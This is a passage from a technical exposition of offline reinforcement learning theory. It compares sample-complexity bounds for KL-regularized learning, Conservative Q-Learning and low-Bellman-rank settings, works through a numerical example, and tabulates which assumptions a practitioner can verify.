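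In the example with $s_A$ and $s_B$, a KL penalty relative to the behaviour policy also forbids $x$ and $y$, because that policy never takes them. The regularized value of $s_A$ is therefore 0 and that of $s_B$ is 1. A class that contains the regularized $Q^\star$ must give the two hidden groups different values, which solves the learner's problem. A different reference policy might not help. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* that the log must contain every action the reference policy takes in the states the regularized optimal policy visits.

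For the KL penalty, Liu and colleagues limit the loss to

$$3\left(1+\frac{4H}{\alpha}\right)\left(1+\frac{H^3}{\alpha}\right)\sqrt{\mathrm{Est}}.$$

Their proof uses the fact that a small change to the optimal policy lowers the objective in proportion to the square of the change. With completeness or density ratios, the required number of transitions is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. This result includes the KL penalty in the loss, while the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ result of Uehara and colleagues counts only the rewards, so the two are bounds on different losses, although Liu and colleagues present theirs as an improvement. When Liu and colleagues count only the rewards, their error also shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, but they no longer need the behaviour policy to be the reference policy, and they remove a polynomial factor in the number of actions.

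Neither result compares the learner with the best policy for the original rewards. That comparison requires $\alpha$ to shrink as the log grows, and the guarantee by Uehara and colleagues then needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ transitions. Substituting a shrinking $\alpha$ into the bound above gives $\varepsilon^{-6}$ if coverage stays bounded.

With a manageable number of states, regularized learning can be faster still. Hao and colleagues analyse Q-learning, which updates one table entry after each logged transition, and prove that the number of episodes needed grows only like $1/\varepsilon$ for the regularized objective. Their version without pessimism also has this rate, but its bound contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\alpha}$, which is about $10^{48}$ for $H=10$ steps and $\alpha=1$. Adding pessimism removes this factor and gives a bound of order $H^7SKC/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ for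 $S$ states, $K$ actions and density ratios of at most $C$.

#### Conservative Q-Learning

Liu and colleagues also apply their analysis to Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a widely used method that Kumar and co-authors introduced in 2020. CQL does not build a confidence set. In the regularized version that Liu and colleagues study, it minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(s_i)-f(s_i,a_i)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\big(f(s_i,a_i)-(\hat{\mathcal T}f)(s_i,a_i)\big)^2,$$

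where $f(s)$ is the best regularized value in state $s$ according to $f$, and $\hat{\mathcal T}f$ is an estimate of the Bellman update from a second function class. The squared term keeps $f$ close to its own update. The other term penalises functions that value their preferred actions far above the logged ones, and so leads to low predictions at the start.

Assuming completeness, realizability, and a log whose state distribution at each step follows from the one before, they prove that the loss is at most of order

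$$\frac{H^4}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac{\lambda H^2\log(N|G|/\delta)}{n}+\frac{HC}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $G$ is the second class. If $\lambda$ grows like $\sqrt n$, the loss shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Earlier analyses of CQL covered only tabular processes.

### The full bound for low Bellman rank

Each condition on the decision works with each way of estimating $Q^\star$. With completeness or density ratios, $\mathrm{Est}$ shrinks like $1/n$. With low Bellman rank and anonymous pairs, it shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, by Lemma 8. The amount of data for a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore grows as follows:

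| Condition on the decision | Completeness or density ratios | Low Bellman rank with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Actions on a circle ($p=2$) | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ |
| KL penalty (regularized objective) | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |

For low Bellman rank with a value gap, Lemma 8 limits the squared error per step to $2C_\nu\epsilon_n$, where $C_\nu$ is the policy feature coverage and $\epsilon_n=H^2\sqrt{\log(2N/\delta)/(2n)}$. Adding up the errors over $H$ steps multiplies the square by $H^2$, so $\mathrm{Est}\le2H^2C_\nu\epsilon_n$. Substituting this into the gap bound gives

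$$J(\pi^\star)-\mathbb E[J(\hat\pi)]\ \le\ \frac{2H\sqrt{\mathrm{Est}}}{\Delta}\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt2\,H^3\sqrt{C_\nu}}{\Delta}\left(\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}\right)^{1/4}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The right side is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{32\,C_\nu^2H^{12}\log(2N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4\Delta^4}.$$

Halving either $\varepsilon$ or the gap multiplies the required number of pairs by 16. With a million candidates, ten steps, $\delta=0.05$, perfect coverage, a gap of 0.1 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible total reward of 10, the formula gives about $5.6\times10^{18}$ pairs. The formula shows that the requirement is polynomial, but the numbers it gives are too large to use in planning a study.

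The best $\beta$ depends on the gap and the coverage, which the learner does not know. It can instead use $\beta=1/\sqrt{8\epsilon_n}$, which contains only known quantities. The loss is then at most

$$\sqrt2\,H^3\left(\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}\right)^{1/4}\left(C_\nu+\frac1{\Delta^2}\right).$$

The rate is still $n^{-1/4}$, but a small gap costs more. In the same example, the required number of pairs rises to about $3.6\times10^{21}$.

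This guarantee needs good coverage of the optimal policy itself. In the 2022 oracle inequality, the learner could compete with any well-covered policy, but Liu and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general with candidates for $Q^\star$ alone. They make the rewards of $u$ and $v$ differ by 0.1, and the action with the higher reward may or may not be the one that leads to $s_B$. The gap is now large, and the policy that goes to $s_B$ and takes $z$ is still well covered, but it is no longer always optimal. The learner can quickly find out which action has the higher reward, but it still cannot tell which one leads to $s_B$.

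It is unclear whether low Bellman rank with pairs and good policy feature coverage requires a gap. Theorem 1 concerns single transitions and whole episodes from one randomised policy, not this kind of log. Liu and colleagues have no matching lower bound showing that Ordec measures the difficulty exactly. Minimising Ordec is also computationally hard, because the opponent can choose any process compatible with a surviving candidate.

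#### What a practitioner could check

| Quantity or assumption | Can a practitioner know it? |
|---|---|
| $n$, $H$, $N$ and $\delta$ | yes |
| Valid pairs | often, from how the organisation collected and stored the log |
| Low Bellman rank | only by arguing from the structure of the process |
| $Q^\star$ is in the class | no, although an empty confidence set is evidence against it |
| Gap $\Delta$ | a lower bound at best |
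| Policy feature coverage $C_\nu$ | no, because the embeddings and the optimal policy are unknown |

The lower bound on the gap comes from the confidence set. If every candidate in the set has a gap of at least 0.1, then so does $Q^\star$, provided that $Q^\star$ is in the set. But the learner would have to check the gap at every state, including those that never appear in the log.

A small number of new episodes can allow a more direct check. If $Q^\star$ is still among the plausible value functions, the lowest starting value that any of them predicts is at most the optimal policy's value. In a ten-step process, about 740 episodes are enough to measure a policy's average total reward to within 0.5 with 95% confidence. If the learned policy's measured average is 2 below the lowest prediction, the policy is at least 1.5 worse than the optimal policy. Chen and Jiang use a similar comparison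 when the gap is unknown. They try guesses of $H$, $H/2$, $H/4$ and so on, run the policy that each guess produces, and stop when its measured reward is close to their estimate of the optimal value.
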